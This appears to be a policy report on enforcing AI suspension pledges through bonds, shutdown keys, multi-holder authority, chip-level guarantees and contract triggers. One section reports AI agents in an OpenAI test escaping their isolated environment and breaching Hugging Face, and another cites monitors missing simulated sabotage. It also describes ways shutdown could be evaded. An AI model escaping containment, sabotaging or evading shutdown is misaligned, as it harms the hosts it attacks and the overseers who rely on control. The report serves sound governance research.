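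Courts allow a narrow exception for fraud. In the classic case, *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (New York, 1941), a buyer alleged that a seller in India had filled crates with cow hair and rubbish, then presented papers describing the contents as bristles. The judge held that the buyer could stop the bank from paying if this was true. Modern US law requires a forged document or a material fraud, so an honest mistake is not enough. The bank must therefore pay if an evaluator misreads A's logs and certifies a breach in good faith. A may be able to get an injunction if the holder knows that A complied and signs the statement anyway.

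The risk to A and to the recipient therefore depends on which documents the letter requires. If the holder's signature is enough, the recipient is almost certain to be paid, but A is almost certain to lose money whenever the holder gets it wrong. If the letter requires a final court judgment, A is well protected, but the recipient may wait for years. A certificate from an evaluator whom both sides chose in advance is a compromise between the two.

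Fast payment lets A post a smaller bond. The earlier estimate of the forfeiture probability, p, assumed a 70% chance that the forfeiture would survive a challenge by A's lawyers. If a letter of credit raised that to 95%, p would rise from about 0.5 to 0.68 and the minimum bond would fall from $16 billion to less than $11 billion. A letter may also be cheaper. At a fee of 1.5% a year, $16 billion of cover costs A $240 million, compared with $1.3 billion for the same amount in cash. But a cautious bank will ask for collateral, which removes much of the saving.

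A would probably need a group of banks to issue the letter, because US law generally limits a national bank's unsecured exposure to one borrower to 15% of its capital. A single bank would need about $107 billion of capital to issue the whole letter. Letters also tend to run for a year at a time, and a bank that has become worried about A may decline to renew. If that happens and A has found no replacement, the letter should let the holder draw the full amount. Otherwise the cover could lapse just before the pledge is needed.

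### The rule against penalties

After the bank has paid, A may still sue to recover part of the money. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes a breach instead of protecting a proper interest of the other side. The rule began with bonds. A borrower of £100 might sign a bond for £200 that became void if he repaid on time, and English judges eventually limited the lender to recovering his loss.

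The leading English case is now *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Makdessi had sold a large stake in a Middle Eastern advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose the remaining instalments of the price and could be made to sell the buyer his other shares cheaply. The court upheld both terms. It held that a term is a penalty if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise kept. In a companion case, the court also upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces. This reasoning helps a holder such as a public trust, which would lose no money if A restarted its model.

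American courts usually apply a stricter test. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a widely followed summary of US law, an agreed sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. A separate rule on bonds makes a penalty unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss. Suppose A restarts while its rival B is suspended, and B permanently loses customers worth $3 billion. A court could cut a $16 billion forfeiture to about $3 billion. The bond is so large because it equals A's gain divided by the chance of catching A, neither of which measures B's loss.

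Drafters can lower the risk by choosing English law, recording in the contract why the parties need the suspension and why nobody could calculate the loss later, and making the forfeiture grow with each day of unauthorised use. They can also replace the forfeiture with a price. English courts apply the rule only to sums due on breach, so the contract might allow A to run the model in return for $16 billion. But courts look at the substance of such terms as well as their labels. A would also break no promise by restarting, so regulators and employees would have less to hold against it. If those other costs of exposure fell from $4 billion to nothing, the payment would have to rise to $20 billion.

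A bond required by statute can be easier to enforce than one that relies on contract drafting alone. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), a railroad gave Rhode Island a $100,000 bond promising to finish a line by a certain date, but missed the date and went bankrupt. The US Supreme Court let the state keep the full sum without proof of loss because the legislature had made the bond a condition of the railroad's rights. A private pact between A and B lacks that statutory backing, which may be the best legal argument for involving a state even when the developers are willing to act alone.

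### Who should receive the money

If A's forfeited money goes to B, B will watch A closely, and its engineers know what to look for. But B also has a reason to allege a breach that never happened. Even a 5% chance of winning a false claim for $16 billion is worth $800 million, which would justify spending heavily on litigation. If A and B each forfeit to the other and both restart, the two payments cancel, so mutual bonds deter either company from restarting alone but do little to stop them from restarting together.

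A public fund has less reason to invent a breach, particularly if its managers' pay and budget do not depend on forfeitures. The money could support safety research or compensate people the system has harmed. Compensating customers for lost service would be a mistake if they also had to report breaches, because most of them want the model back. A public fund's staff may not try very hard, since they gain little by pursuing A through a long dispute. A can also offer political favours or future donations to a fund that lets the matter drop.

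Destroying the money removes the reward for false accusations, but then nobody loses anything if the holder quietly waives the claim. It is also legally awkward, because a payment that compensates no one looks very much like a penalty. Destroying money is also hard to do. For example, if a blockchain program destroys tokens that a company has promised to redeem for dollars, the company no longer has to redeem them and keeps the dollars.

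The least bad arrangement is probably to separate the roles. An evaluator that receives none of the money decides whether the pledge was breached, a public fund receives most of the money, and an employee whose report exposes the breach gets a fixed share. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. With a $16 billion bond, even a 1% share is $160 million, which is enough to outweigh considerable loyalty to an employer but might also tempt someone to fabricate evidence.

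### Coal mines and oil wells

American mining has used forfeitable bonds for almost fifty years. Under a 1977 law, a coal company must post a bond before it digs and gets it back after restoring the land. The regulator sets the bond at the estimated cost of restoration, so that it can hire someone else if the company fails to restore the land. A suspension pledge has no such fallback, because the holder cannot pay another firm to stop A's model. Mining bonds are therefore better evidence of whether holders keep enough money and manage to collect it than of whether the threat of forfeiture changes behaviour.

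Regulators collect on bonds, but often too little. States and the federal mining office told GAO that operators had forfeited more than 450 coal bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the required reclamation in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. Regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough in the rest. Some bonds fell short because operators had mined outside the approved plan, and others because mines had polluted water and the bond amount did not include the cleanup.

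Raising a bond after trouble has begun rarely works. In 2014 Utah reviewed a mine with a $445,000 bond and asked for another $195,000, but the operator had filed for bankruptcy the year before and never paid. A contract that recalculates A's bond from recent sales must therefore do so while A can still afford the increase. Open-ended duties are also hard to bond, because surety companies prefer a defined task with a clear finish. For this reason, Pennsylvania lets mine operators set up trust funds for water treatment that may go on indefinitely. If A must keep a system suspended until it has fixed a fault, however long that takes, a fund that covers each further month may suit the pledge better than a surety bond with an end date.

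The worst problems came from self-bonds, in which a coal company promises to pay for the clean-up from its own funds. In 2017 self-bonds made up about $1.2 billion of the $10.2 billion in coal bonds that GAO counted. To qualify, a company needed a history of solvency and one of several signs of financial strength, such as a net worth of at least $10 million. It could self-bond for up to 25% of its net worth in the United States, but a regulator in one state might not know what the company had already promised in another.

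Three of the largest US coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. GAO, citing the federal mining office, puts their self-bonds at about $2 billion, while Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016) gives roughly $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. In 2015 Wyoming ordered one operator to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the operator went bankrupt before doing so. The state let it keep mining without a valid bond because revenue from the mine seemed the most likely way to pay for restoration. In return, Wyoming got a priority claim to $61 million if the company was liquidated. The operator replaced the bond about 17 months after the order.

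A holder could easily end up in Wyoming's position. If A needed revenue from its best model to top up its bond, the holder would be under pressure to let A run that model, even though the bond is meant to back A's promise not to run it.

According to the Interior Department, all three companies had replaced their self-bonds by October 2017 or were expected to, so taxpayers may have avoided the worst losses. But that was because the companies survived bankruptcy, and the self-bonds themselves had secured very little. GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonding for coal mining, as the federal government had done in 2001 for the mining of metals and similar minerals on its land. GAO reports that Congress had not acted as of February 2026.

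A bond backed by someone else's money can still fail if it is far too small, as oil wells show. Companies that drill on federal land must post a bond for plugging their wells and cleaning up. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers*, which draws on official figures, the government held about $425 million for 110,000 wells in 2023. That is $3,873 per well, against an average clean-up cost of $71,000, so a company that abandoned an average well and forfeited its bond came out about $67,000 ahead. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) reports that in less than two years the government identified 89 more wells that it would have to clean up because the bonds were too small. GAO also warns that tribes may have to pay for clean-up on their land or live with unplugged wells.

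The minimum bond for an oil and gas lease had been $10,000 since 1960, and the minimum for all of a company's leases in a state had been $25,000 since 1951. In 2024 the government raised them to $150,000 and $500,000, but it never fully applied the higher figures. The Bureau of Land Management postponed the deadline for statewide bonds to June 2027, as it announced in *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*, and in June 2026 it proposed returning to the old amounts, which the SBA Office of Advocacy lists. The proposal, *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), argues that high bonds tie up capital unproductively and discourage drilling, and that officials can still raise a risky company's bond after a review.

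The argument about capital is correct, and A would make it too, adding that a rival abroad has no bond to pay for. The oil industry could reduce its bonds by asking for lower minimums, so it didn't need a loophole. If a public agency can change the size of A's bond, other signatories should have a right to object before the agency reduces it.

### Bonds that cost the pledgor nothing

An AI developer's self-guarantee would probably look more respectable than a coal company's. A's parent company might sign the guarantee, or A's insurance subsidiary might issue a surety bond. Either way, the money comes from the same corporate group, so the holder has little protection if the whole group is in trouble. The parties can exclude these arrangements by requiring in the contract a guarantor that A does not own or fund, and by checking who has promised to repay whom.

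Some pledgors may instead try to delay forfeiture. In a letter to GAO, House Natural Resources Committee Democrats complained that coal companies were idling mines to put off the cost of restoring them. A might similarly keep an investigation open so that the forfeiture trigger never occurs and the bond stays intact while the model runs. A fixed deadline for the finding would limit this, especially if A forfeits the bond when it fails to hand over its records in time.

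Reimbursement is harder to stop, because A really does lose the bond and someone else then repays it. A's largest investor might promise to put in $12 billion if the holder takes the $16 billion bond, or 150 business customers might each agree to pay an $80 million "restoration fee" once the model is back. Either way, A's net loss on the bond is only $4 billion. If exposure costs A another $4 billion and the chance of forfeiture is 50%, its expected loss from cheating is $4 billion, against a gain of $10 billion. If the promised reimbursement is fixed at $12 billion, the holder would have to raise the bond to $28 billion to restore the original deterrent. If it instead covers three quarters of whatever A forfeits, the bond would have to be $64 billion.

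Customers and investors both have a motive to reimburse the company, since customers want the service and investors share in the profits of a restart. An ordinary sale of new shares is harmless because the buyers get equal value for their money and the existing owners bear the loss. The sale becomes reimbursement when the buyers knowingly overpay. A private company's shares have no market price, so an outsider might never be able to tell the difference.

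Banning reimbursement has some precedent. US securities rules require listed companies to recover execut​ives' bonuses based on misstated accounts and forbid the companies to compensate the executives for the loss. A suspension pledge could similarly ban reimbursement, require A to disclose its agreements with major investors and customers, and treat a secret promise to reimburse as a separate breach. These terms would make written promises of reimbursement risky. They would not catch an investor who says nothing beforehand and is unusually generous afterwards, though A could not be sure of that generosity when deciding whether to cheat.

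### Proposals that pay on harm or illegal conduct

Several AI proposals use the language of bonds and insurance, but most pay only after AI has caused harm. A suspension bond must pay when A breaks its promise, even if the restarted model never hurts anyone. In a discussion of *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson's idea of making developers liable for runaway AI, one commenter objected that liability applies to harms, not risks, and that nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Another replied that Hanson expects many near misses for each extreme disaster, and that courts could penalise the near misses. A suspension bond can pay without a near miss, but the promise must be exact enough for someone to prove that A broke it.

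With an AI risk bond, a developer borrows from investors and the money goes into escrow. If the developer's system causes an event defined in the bond's terms, the money goes to the victims. Otherwise the investors get it back with interest. They demand more interest if they think the system is dangerous or poorly understood, so a developer can borrow more cheaply by making the system safer and disclosing more about it. Catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes, work much the same way. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI in which each developer's payments would also rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices.

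In both schemes the investors lose the money when the bond pays out. That makes sense for compensating victims, but with a suspension pledge it would let A break its promise at the investors' expense. The bond would also cost A more than tying up its own cash. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and estimates that investors would want 10% to 14%. At 12%, cover of $16 billion would cost A $1.9 billion a year. The proposal expects an initial market of only $350 million to $500 million, based on five developers each paying about $10 million a year.

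A small bond of this type could still be useful beside the main one. Suppose investors put up $300 million that they lose if A breaks its pledge. The interest rate they demand would give the public a rough running estimate of how likely a breach is. The rate's level would be hard to interpret, since investors in new kinds of risk want to be paid several times their expected loss, but a sudden jump would be a warning. The holder would have to watch for insider trading by people at A.

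Fine-insured bounties are closer to a suspension bond because payment depends on conduct. In Hanson's scheme for criminal law, an offender pays a large fine to whoever proves the offence, and compulsory insurance ensures that the fine can be paid. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* proposes applying this scheme to prohibited AI development, preferably by treaty, but if necessary through a coalition or a single powerful country that enforces its law abroad. Offenders who could not pay would go to jail. A bond deposited in advance would reduce the need for jail, and it could operate by contract before any ban existed.

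The bounty is the part most worth adopting. Employees are the people most likely to know about secret internal use, and a reward might persuade one of them to report it. If the reward raised p for such use from 0.2 to 0.5, the minimum bond would fall from $46 billion to $16 billion. However, *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent* describes a loophole in which offenders turn themselves in and so pay the fine to themselves. A could likewise have a friendly employee report the breach and hand back the reward. Limiting the reward to a small share of the bond makes this pointless, since A would still lose the rest.

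No AI developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Ben Gil Friedman (2025) proposes that the other developers cover whatever the responsible one cannot, in proportion to how risky each of them is. This would give developers a reason to monitor one another and agree on safety practices. He suggests making the responsible developer exhaust its own funds first, to discourage developers from taking risks at their rivals' expense, with exceptions where its collapse might make everyone less safe.

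Applied to suspension pledges, this would mean that B and a third developer, C, guarantee part of A's bond. This would help if A could not raise $16 billion alone, and B and C would want to inspect A before signing. But guarantors lose money when somebody proves a breach. Secret use of a model is easier to hide than a catastrophe, so a guarantor that discovered such use would do better to press A privately to stop than to tell the holder. If B instead received the bond when A broke its pledge, it would have a strong incentive to report breaches, including doubtful ones.

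## Handing over the power to shut systems down

Under a forfeitable bond, developer A can still run its model but must pay if it does. Shutdown authority is meant to stop A from running the model without permission from an outside holder. If this works, A has no revenue from a breach to weigh against a penalty, although it may still spend a great deal on getting around the holder.

A legal right to order a shutdown is not enough, because the developer can still refuse. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after a serious incident. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The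 developer's own staff would carry out the order, and a developer that disobeyed would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. A's best model brings in $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, so A could pay the maximum fine and still keep more than half of the model's revenue. The government could also sue, which would probably worry A more, but a lawsuit takes time.

In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown of AI systems in an emergency (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier and Klaassen object that lawmakers have not made clear who would use this power, what it would stop or what would justify it. A suspension pledge can settle these questions in advance because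 A agrees to the terms. A can also give the holder control of something the model needs to run.

### Where a holder could stop one request

Suppose a doctor dictates a note and the clinic's software sends it to A's model to tidy up. The request carries the clinic's account credentials (a secret code that identifies the customer). A's gateway checks them, then passes the request over the network to a data centre. A server there has already copied the model's weights from encrypted storage, decrypted them with a key and loaded them into its chips' memory. The chips work out an answer, and the server sends the tidied note back to the clinic.

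| What the holder controls | Where the request stops | What could still run | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account credentials | At the gateway | Internal use and partners' copies | Nobody |
| Key to the weights | At the server, once it has to reload the model | Servers that loaded the model earlier, until they restart | Nobody, if the key opens only this model |
| Data centre's network | On the way in or out | Work inside the building and copies elsewhere | Everyone who uses that data centre |
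| Data centre's power | At the server | Copies elsewhere | Everyone who uses that data centre |
| Licence that the chips check | At the calculation | Chips that need no licence | Everyone who uses those chips, unless the licence is specific to the model |

Blocking credentials is quick and precise. Salesforce, a business software company, already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works this way, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The switch can halt a single request, one AI agent or a whole company's account. But A issues its own credentials and can replace any that are blocked. Its researchers may also reach the model without going through the customer gateway, so a holder that controls only customer accounts can stop sales without stopping internal use.

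The key that decrypts the weights is probably the best single thing to hand over, because withholding it would stop A's researchers as well as its customers from using the model. It would not stop them immediately, since a server that has already loaded the model does not need the key again. The contract could require every server to reload the model once a day, so that a refusal to supply the key would take full effect within 24 hours. The arrangement also depends on there being no unencrypted copy of the weights elsewhere.

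Cutting the power or the network is faster but affects many other people. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 CSET briefing for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, points out that every level of the system has both narrow and blunt ways to stop it. It also notes that the party with technical control may not be the developer. For example, a cloud company with its own commercial interests often controls the power and network. The briefing advises anyone issuing a shutdown order to identify the source of the problem, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls that mechanism and how to confirm that it worked. Officials might spend hours on these questions in an emergency, so the parties to a pledge can answer them in advance in a schedule to the contract, with telephone numbers.

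### When the holder does nothing

With a stop order, the model runs until the holder acts to halt it, whereas with an expiring permission, it halts on a set date unless the holder renews the permission. A conscientious holder who is always available would get much the same result from either.

A stop order and an expiring permission have different effects when the holder fails to act. If the holder is asleep, or a court has forbidden the holder to act, the model keeps running under a stop order but halts under an expiring permission. Bribery is also easier with a stop order, because A only has to pay the holder to do nothing, which leaves little evidence. With an expiring permission, A has to buy a new signature every time the permission runs out, and the model halts if the bribed holder loses their nerve and doesn't sign.

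People with the power to stop a system may also see a warning and decide not to stop it. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool had alerted staff on 27 June to suspicious network activity, which they traced to agents in a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

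A stop on 27 June might not have prevented this. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents then got out through a different weakness. Still, the responders had an alert and the authority to act on it, and they let the test run. If permission for the test had been set to expire, somebody would have had to sign for it to continue, and people may be less willing to do that than to leave a running test alone.

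The longer an expiring permission lasts, the longer A can keep running the model after the holder loses confidence in A. If the holder renews the permission every 30 days and loses confidence the day after signing, A can run the model for another 29 days and take in about $1.6 billion. A one-day permission would reduce that to $55 million but would need 365 renewals a year, any of which could fail by accident. A monthly permission combined with a stop order for emergencies seems a sensible compromise, because a holder who misses an emergency would delay the halt by at most a month.

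The internet's address system has depended on expiring permissions since 2010. About every three months ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, holds a ceremony to sign keys for a later quarter. Normally at least three of seven volunteers must come to a secure site to unlock the equipment. In February 2020 a failed safe lock delayed the ceremony by a few days, but this caused no disruption because the existing signatures had weeks left to run. That April, when the pandemic had stopped most travel, ICANN signed nine months of keys at once. This was reasonable for a service that everyone wants to keep running, but if the holder of a suspension pledge did the same, A would have nine months without a check.

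### Three holders out of five

A single holder is easy to bribe, sue or distract. Split authority spreads the decision over n holders and requires k of them to agree. If each acts independently with probability q, the chance that at least k of them act is

P = Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders from n.

Suppose a stop is justified and each of five holders is independently willing to act with probability 0.7. The chances that exactly three, four or five act are 31%, 36% and 17%, so if three must agree, the stop happens about 84% of the time. Now suppose the alarm is false and each holder wrongly acts 5% of the time. Three or more do so together only about 0.1% of the time, but if any one holder can act alone, a wrongful stop happens 23% of the time.

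| Holders who must agree to stop, out of five | Chance of a justified stop | Chance of a wrongful stop at each false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 23% |
| 2 | 97% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.00003% |

Requiring two of the five holders to agree may be better than requiring three, even though three is a majority. Lowering the threshold from three to two raises the chance of a justified stop by 13 percentage points and the chance of a wrongful one by about 2. If false alarms are as common as real ones, the lower threshold is better unless a wrongful stop does more than six times as much harm as a missed justified stop. If false alarms are ten times as common as real ones, the lower threshold is better only if a wrongful stop does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a missed one. A wrongful stop that takes a week to reverse costs A about $385 million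 in sales, so A will want the higher threshold.

All of these figures assume that the holders fail independently. Suppose each still errs 5% of the time, but in 2% of false alarms the same faulty evaluation misleads all five. The chance of a wrongful stop under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.1% to about 2%. If all five rely only on that evaluation, the chance is 5%, the same as with a single holder.

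Shared obstacles also prevent justified stops. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something blocks all five holders at once, such as a court order or pressure from a government they all depend on. If each holder acts 87.5% of the time when nothing blocks them, each still acts 70% of the time overall, but the stop happens only 79% of the time. Adding holders barely helps, because the chance of a justified stop can never exceed 80% with the shared obstacle, whereas it would be 92% with eleven independent holders and a majority of six. Holders in different countries, with different funders and their own sources of evidence, help more than a larger number of similar ones.

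With an expiring permission, the holders must agree to let the model run, so requiring more signatures makes a halt more likely, whereas with a stop order it makes a halt less likely. If four of five must sign each renewal, two refusals halt the model, so the chances are those in the table's row for two holders. If all five must sign, any one of them can halt it, and the chance of a wrongful halt is 23% at each renewal.

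When three of five holders must sign, a stop order and an expiring permission give the same chance of a justified halt unless some holders cannot be reached. Suppose the 30% chance that a holder fails to act consists of a 10% chance that it sides with A and a 20% chance that it cannot be reached. Under an expiring permission, only the holders who side with A will sign to renew it, and three or more do so less than 1% of the time. The justified halt is then about 99% likely, compared with 84% under a stop order.

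But unreachable holders can also halt a safe model. If each holder has a 20% chance of being out of reach, and wrongly refuses to sign 5% of the time when reachable, the model halts by mistake at 9% of renewals. Over twelve monthly renewals, the chance of at least one mistaken halt is 69%, which customers would be unlikely to accept. A two-week window for signing might cut the chance that a holder is out of reach to 1%, which would lower the yearly risk to about 2%. With daily renewals, the yearly risk would be roughly 50% even if each holder were out of reach only 1% of the time.

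Cryptography can enforce a rule of this kind. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key among several people. To let any three of five holders recover the key, a computer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the curve. Three holders can work out the key because three points determine a parabola, but two learn nothing about it because a parabola through their points could cross the axis at any height. (Real systems use whole-number arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.) The method suits secrets that only need to be unlocked once, because anyone who sees the recovered key could keep it. For a permission that expires, each holder should instead sign a dated permit, and the servers should load the weights only when they have three valid signatures.

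### Chips that need permission to work

If A's staff program the servers that check for signatures, A can reprogram them. Building the check into the chips would make this much harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All the chip's data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, which can enforce rules about what the chip does. It can also send outsiders signed statements about the chip's use without revealing the underlying data. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys.

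To pledge a suspension, developer A would install a rule that its chips may not run a named model before a certain date. Until then, the guarantee processor would reject any attempt to change the rule, even by A itself, under its current board or a later one. Developer B could check a signed statement that the rule was in force, so it would not have to trust A's managers or any human trigger holder.

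An irrevocable commitment stays in force even if it turns out to be a mistake. If the danger finding were shown to be wrong after a week, A would still lose the rest of its $10 billion in sales. The parties could allow four of five holders to lift the rule early, but that brings back Schelling's problem that someone could persuade the third party to release the promise. Shorter commitments, renewed each month, would limit the losses from a mistake but give A a regular chance to leave.

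The same hardware could support expiring permissions. The designers suggest that chips might have to install an update every few months or stop working. They also suggest that the power to set the chips' rules could belong to anyone from the owner to a quorum of states. Using missed updates to suspend one model would also stop unrelated work on the same chips. Licences for particular kinds of computation, or weights that only certain devices can decrypt, would be narrower.

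None of this is ready to use. The designers were confident in April 2025 that some version was technically feasible, but they expected early ones to compromise on security. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that a serious effort could make this possible within a few years. They said only "maybe" to whether five years of such effort could produce a system that detects computing emergencies and responds to them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want a "pause button" for large training runs, concede in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that some of the necessary hardware changes are not ready. In September 2026 Axios still described chips that need an operating licence as a proposal. Versions of the technology exist, but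 the Center for a New American Security, the think tank behind the idea, believes they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has opposed remote disabling. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. He distinguished these from optional software that the user controls. Nvidia had a commercial reason to be emphatic, since Chinese regulators had just questioned it about alleged back doors in chips it sold there. But the security argument is serious, because someone who stole the power to disable chips could shut down a good part of the economy. The argument applies fully to a secret switch controlled by the manufacturer, but has less force against a rule that A installs itself,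 with published code and an end date. Reber's distinction leaves some room for such a rule.

### What developers have built since the summer

OpenAI's monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning as well as their actions, now pages staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. Since the Hugging Face incident, the company has expected staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time, which would give tests something like an expiring permission. Another tool in development would find and halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task.

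OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. An earlier alert is useful, though the staff on call also had an alert on 27 June. The 30-minute rule is probably the more important change, because it removes the need to be certain before stopping. These measures cover research and testing, which a suspension pledge can easily miss, but they don't provide a way to withdraw a model from customers. OpenAI also controls them, so it could switch them off or overrule them.

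Anthropic has concentrated on whether its AI monitors can detect sabotage at all, Axios reports. In one exercise with 40 simulated attacks designed for the test, the monitors missed 20 of the attacks in every one of ten trials and caught eight in every trial. These figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model, but they still show how much a shutdown can depend on detection. If five holders wait for a monitor that detects sabotage half the time, the chance of a justified stop under the three-of-five rule falls from 84% to 42%.

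Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC in September that kill switches that outsiders can check may need to be mandatory (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*). Checking a switch would tell outsiders whether it works but would not let them use it, so whoever made the pledge would still decide whether to stop.

OpenAI attributes much of the agents' activity in July to an internal research model that it never intended to release. The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act might not cover that model, because the Act applies to companies that offer a technology to third parties and its definition of an incident excludes structured testing. Officials could widen some of these definitions each year, but a private pledge can name internal models from the start.

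### Drills and staged shutdown

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes Anthropic, OpenAI and others preparing contingency plans and running scenarios of a runaway AI. A tabletop exercise can show whether people know whom to call, but not whether every server would shut down.

In October 2021, a mistaken command during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and took its services offline for about six hours. The company had regularly practised for the loss of a data centre or a whole region, but never for the loss of the network that joined them. Engineers could not use many of their normal tools and had to get into secure buildings to make repairs. They then restored services gradually, because a sudden return of traffic and power demand could have caused new failures.

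A useful drill for A would begin with a real order from the holders, preferably at night and with two of the five away. An independent observer would time how long the last copy took to stop responding, including copies that researchers and partners use. The observer would also compare A's list of copies with server logs and power readings. A's engineers would then try to restart the model without permission, and the attempt should fail. If they can restart it on their own, the holders control when the model stops but not how long it stays off.

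Switching off the best model for one hour costs A about $2.3 million in sales, so a four-hour drill every quarter would cost about $37 million a year. That is far less than the $1.3 billion a year A would pay to keep a $16 billion bond in cash. But drills provide only limited evidence that a real suspension would work. Twelve successes in a row, which would take three years, would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22% at the 95% confidence level. A four-hour drill also can't reproduce the conditions of a real suspension, which would last six months, with customers pleading for service.

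A sudden stop can itself do damage. An AI agent stopped halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave them unusable in both places. The AI Kill Switch Act lists gentler measures for officials to consider, including slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Under a suspension pledge, A might refuse new customers and new tasks in the first hour, let running tasks reach a safe stopping point by the sixth, and move everyone to an older model by the end of the day. The holders would need a faster option for a model that was causing harm.

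A staged shutdown needs a deadline for each stage, or A could remain at "slower service" indefinitely. It should also proceed automatically unless the holders intervene. If each stage instead needs a fresh decision by at least three of five holders, and each holder acts with probability 0.7, independently each time, a stage has about a 0.84 chance of going ahead. The chance of completing three stages is then 0.84³, or about 59%.

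### Copies, chips and customers out of reach

A holder of the key controls only the copies that need it. The weights of a leading model fit on a few ordinary storage drives, and A cannot prove that it has deleted every unencrypted copy made before the holder became involved. For a model that already exists, the holder must therefore rely on records, informants and the threat that A will lose a bond. If A has already published the weights, withholding the key won't stop others from running them. For its next model, A could agree to encrypt the weights before they first leave the chips that train them, so that no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere.

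Chips present a similar difficulty. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, but running one copy takes far fewer, so a small, unlisted installation could serve A's researchers for months. It might be in another country or use older chips with no licence check. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that rules on AI development will have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, because developers may learn to spread training over many sites. Running a model at a small site is easier still. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI on demand. They say researchers still have to work out which chips would need monitoring after a halt.

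Cutting off some customers at once would endanger other people. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. A clinic can go back to typing its notes, but an ambulance service that uses the model to sort emergency calls may need weeks to retrain its staff. The holders could give such users a short extension on a separate key, with a fixed end date and a cap on usage. If these users accounted for 2% of the model's sales, a 30-day extension would be worth about $33 million to A, too little to give it much reason to break the pledge. The holders should list the eligible users before any danger finding, because afterwards every customer will have a reason to call itself critical.

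## Automatic triggers and how they misfire

Any holder with discretion can hesitate, and developer A has a strong incentive to encourage that. An automatic contract term leaves less room for hesitation because nobody reconsiders whether stopping is wise once the agreed event happens. But somebody still has to decide whether the event has occurred, and most problems with automatic terms begin with that decision.

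### Drafting the two triggers

The suspension trigger obliges A to stop running the model, and the forfeiture trigger makes the bond payable if A doesn't. In a contract between A and its rival B, they might look like this:

| Term | Suspension trigger | Forfeiture trigger (shown for A) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | In an agreed test, A's or B's model completes at least three of ten listed cyberattacks without human help | A's model answers any request, from customers or staff, more than 24 hours after a stop notice, except in agreed safety tests |
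| Evidence | Full logs of the test and a digital fingerprint of the weights | Server logs, power readings or an employee's documents; gaps in A's logs count against it |
| Who certifies | A named evaluator | A panel of three people who had no part in the danger test |
| Deadline | The evaluator reports within five days of the test; A and B stop within 24 hours of notice | The panel rules within 30 days of a complaint |
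| Right to contest | Either developer can demand a second test within a week, but both models stay off meanwhile | A has 14 days to answer before the panel rules; after payment it can only claim a refund in arbitration |

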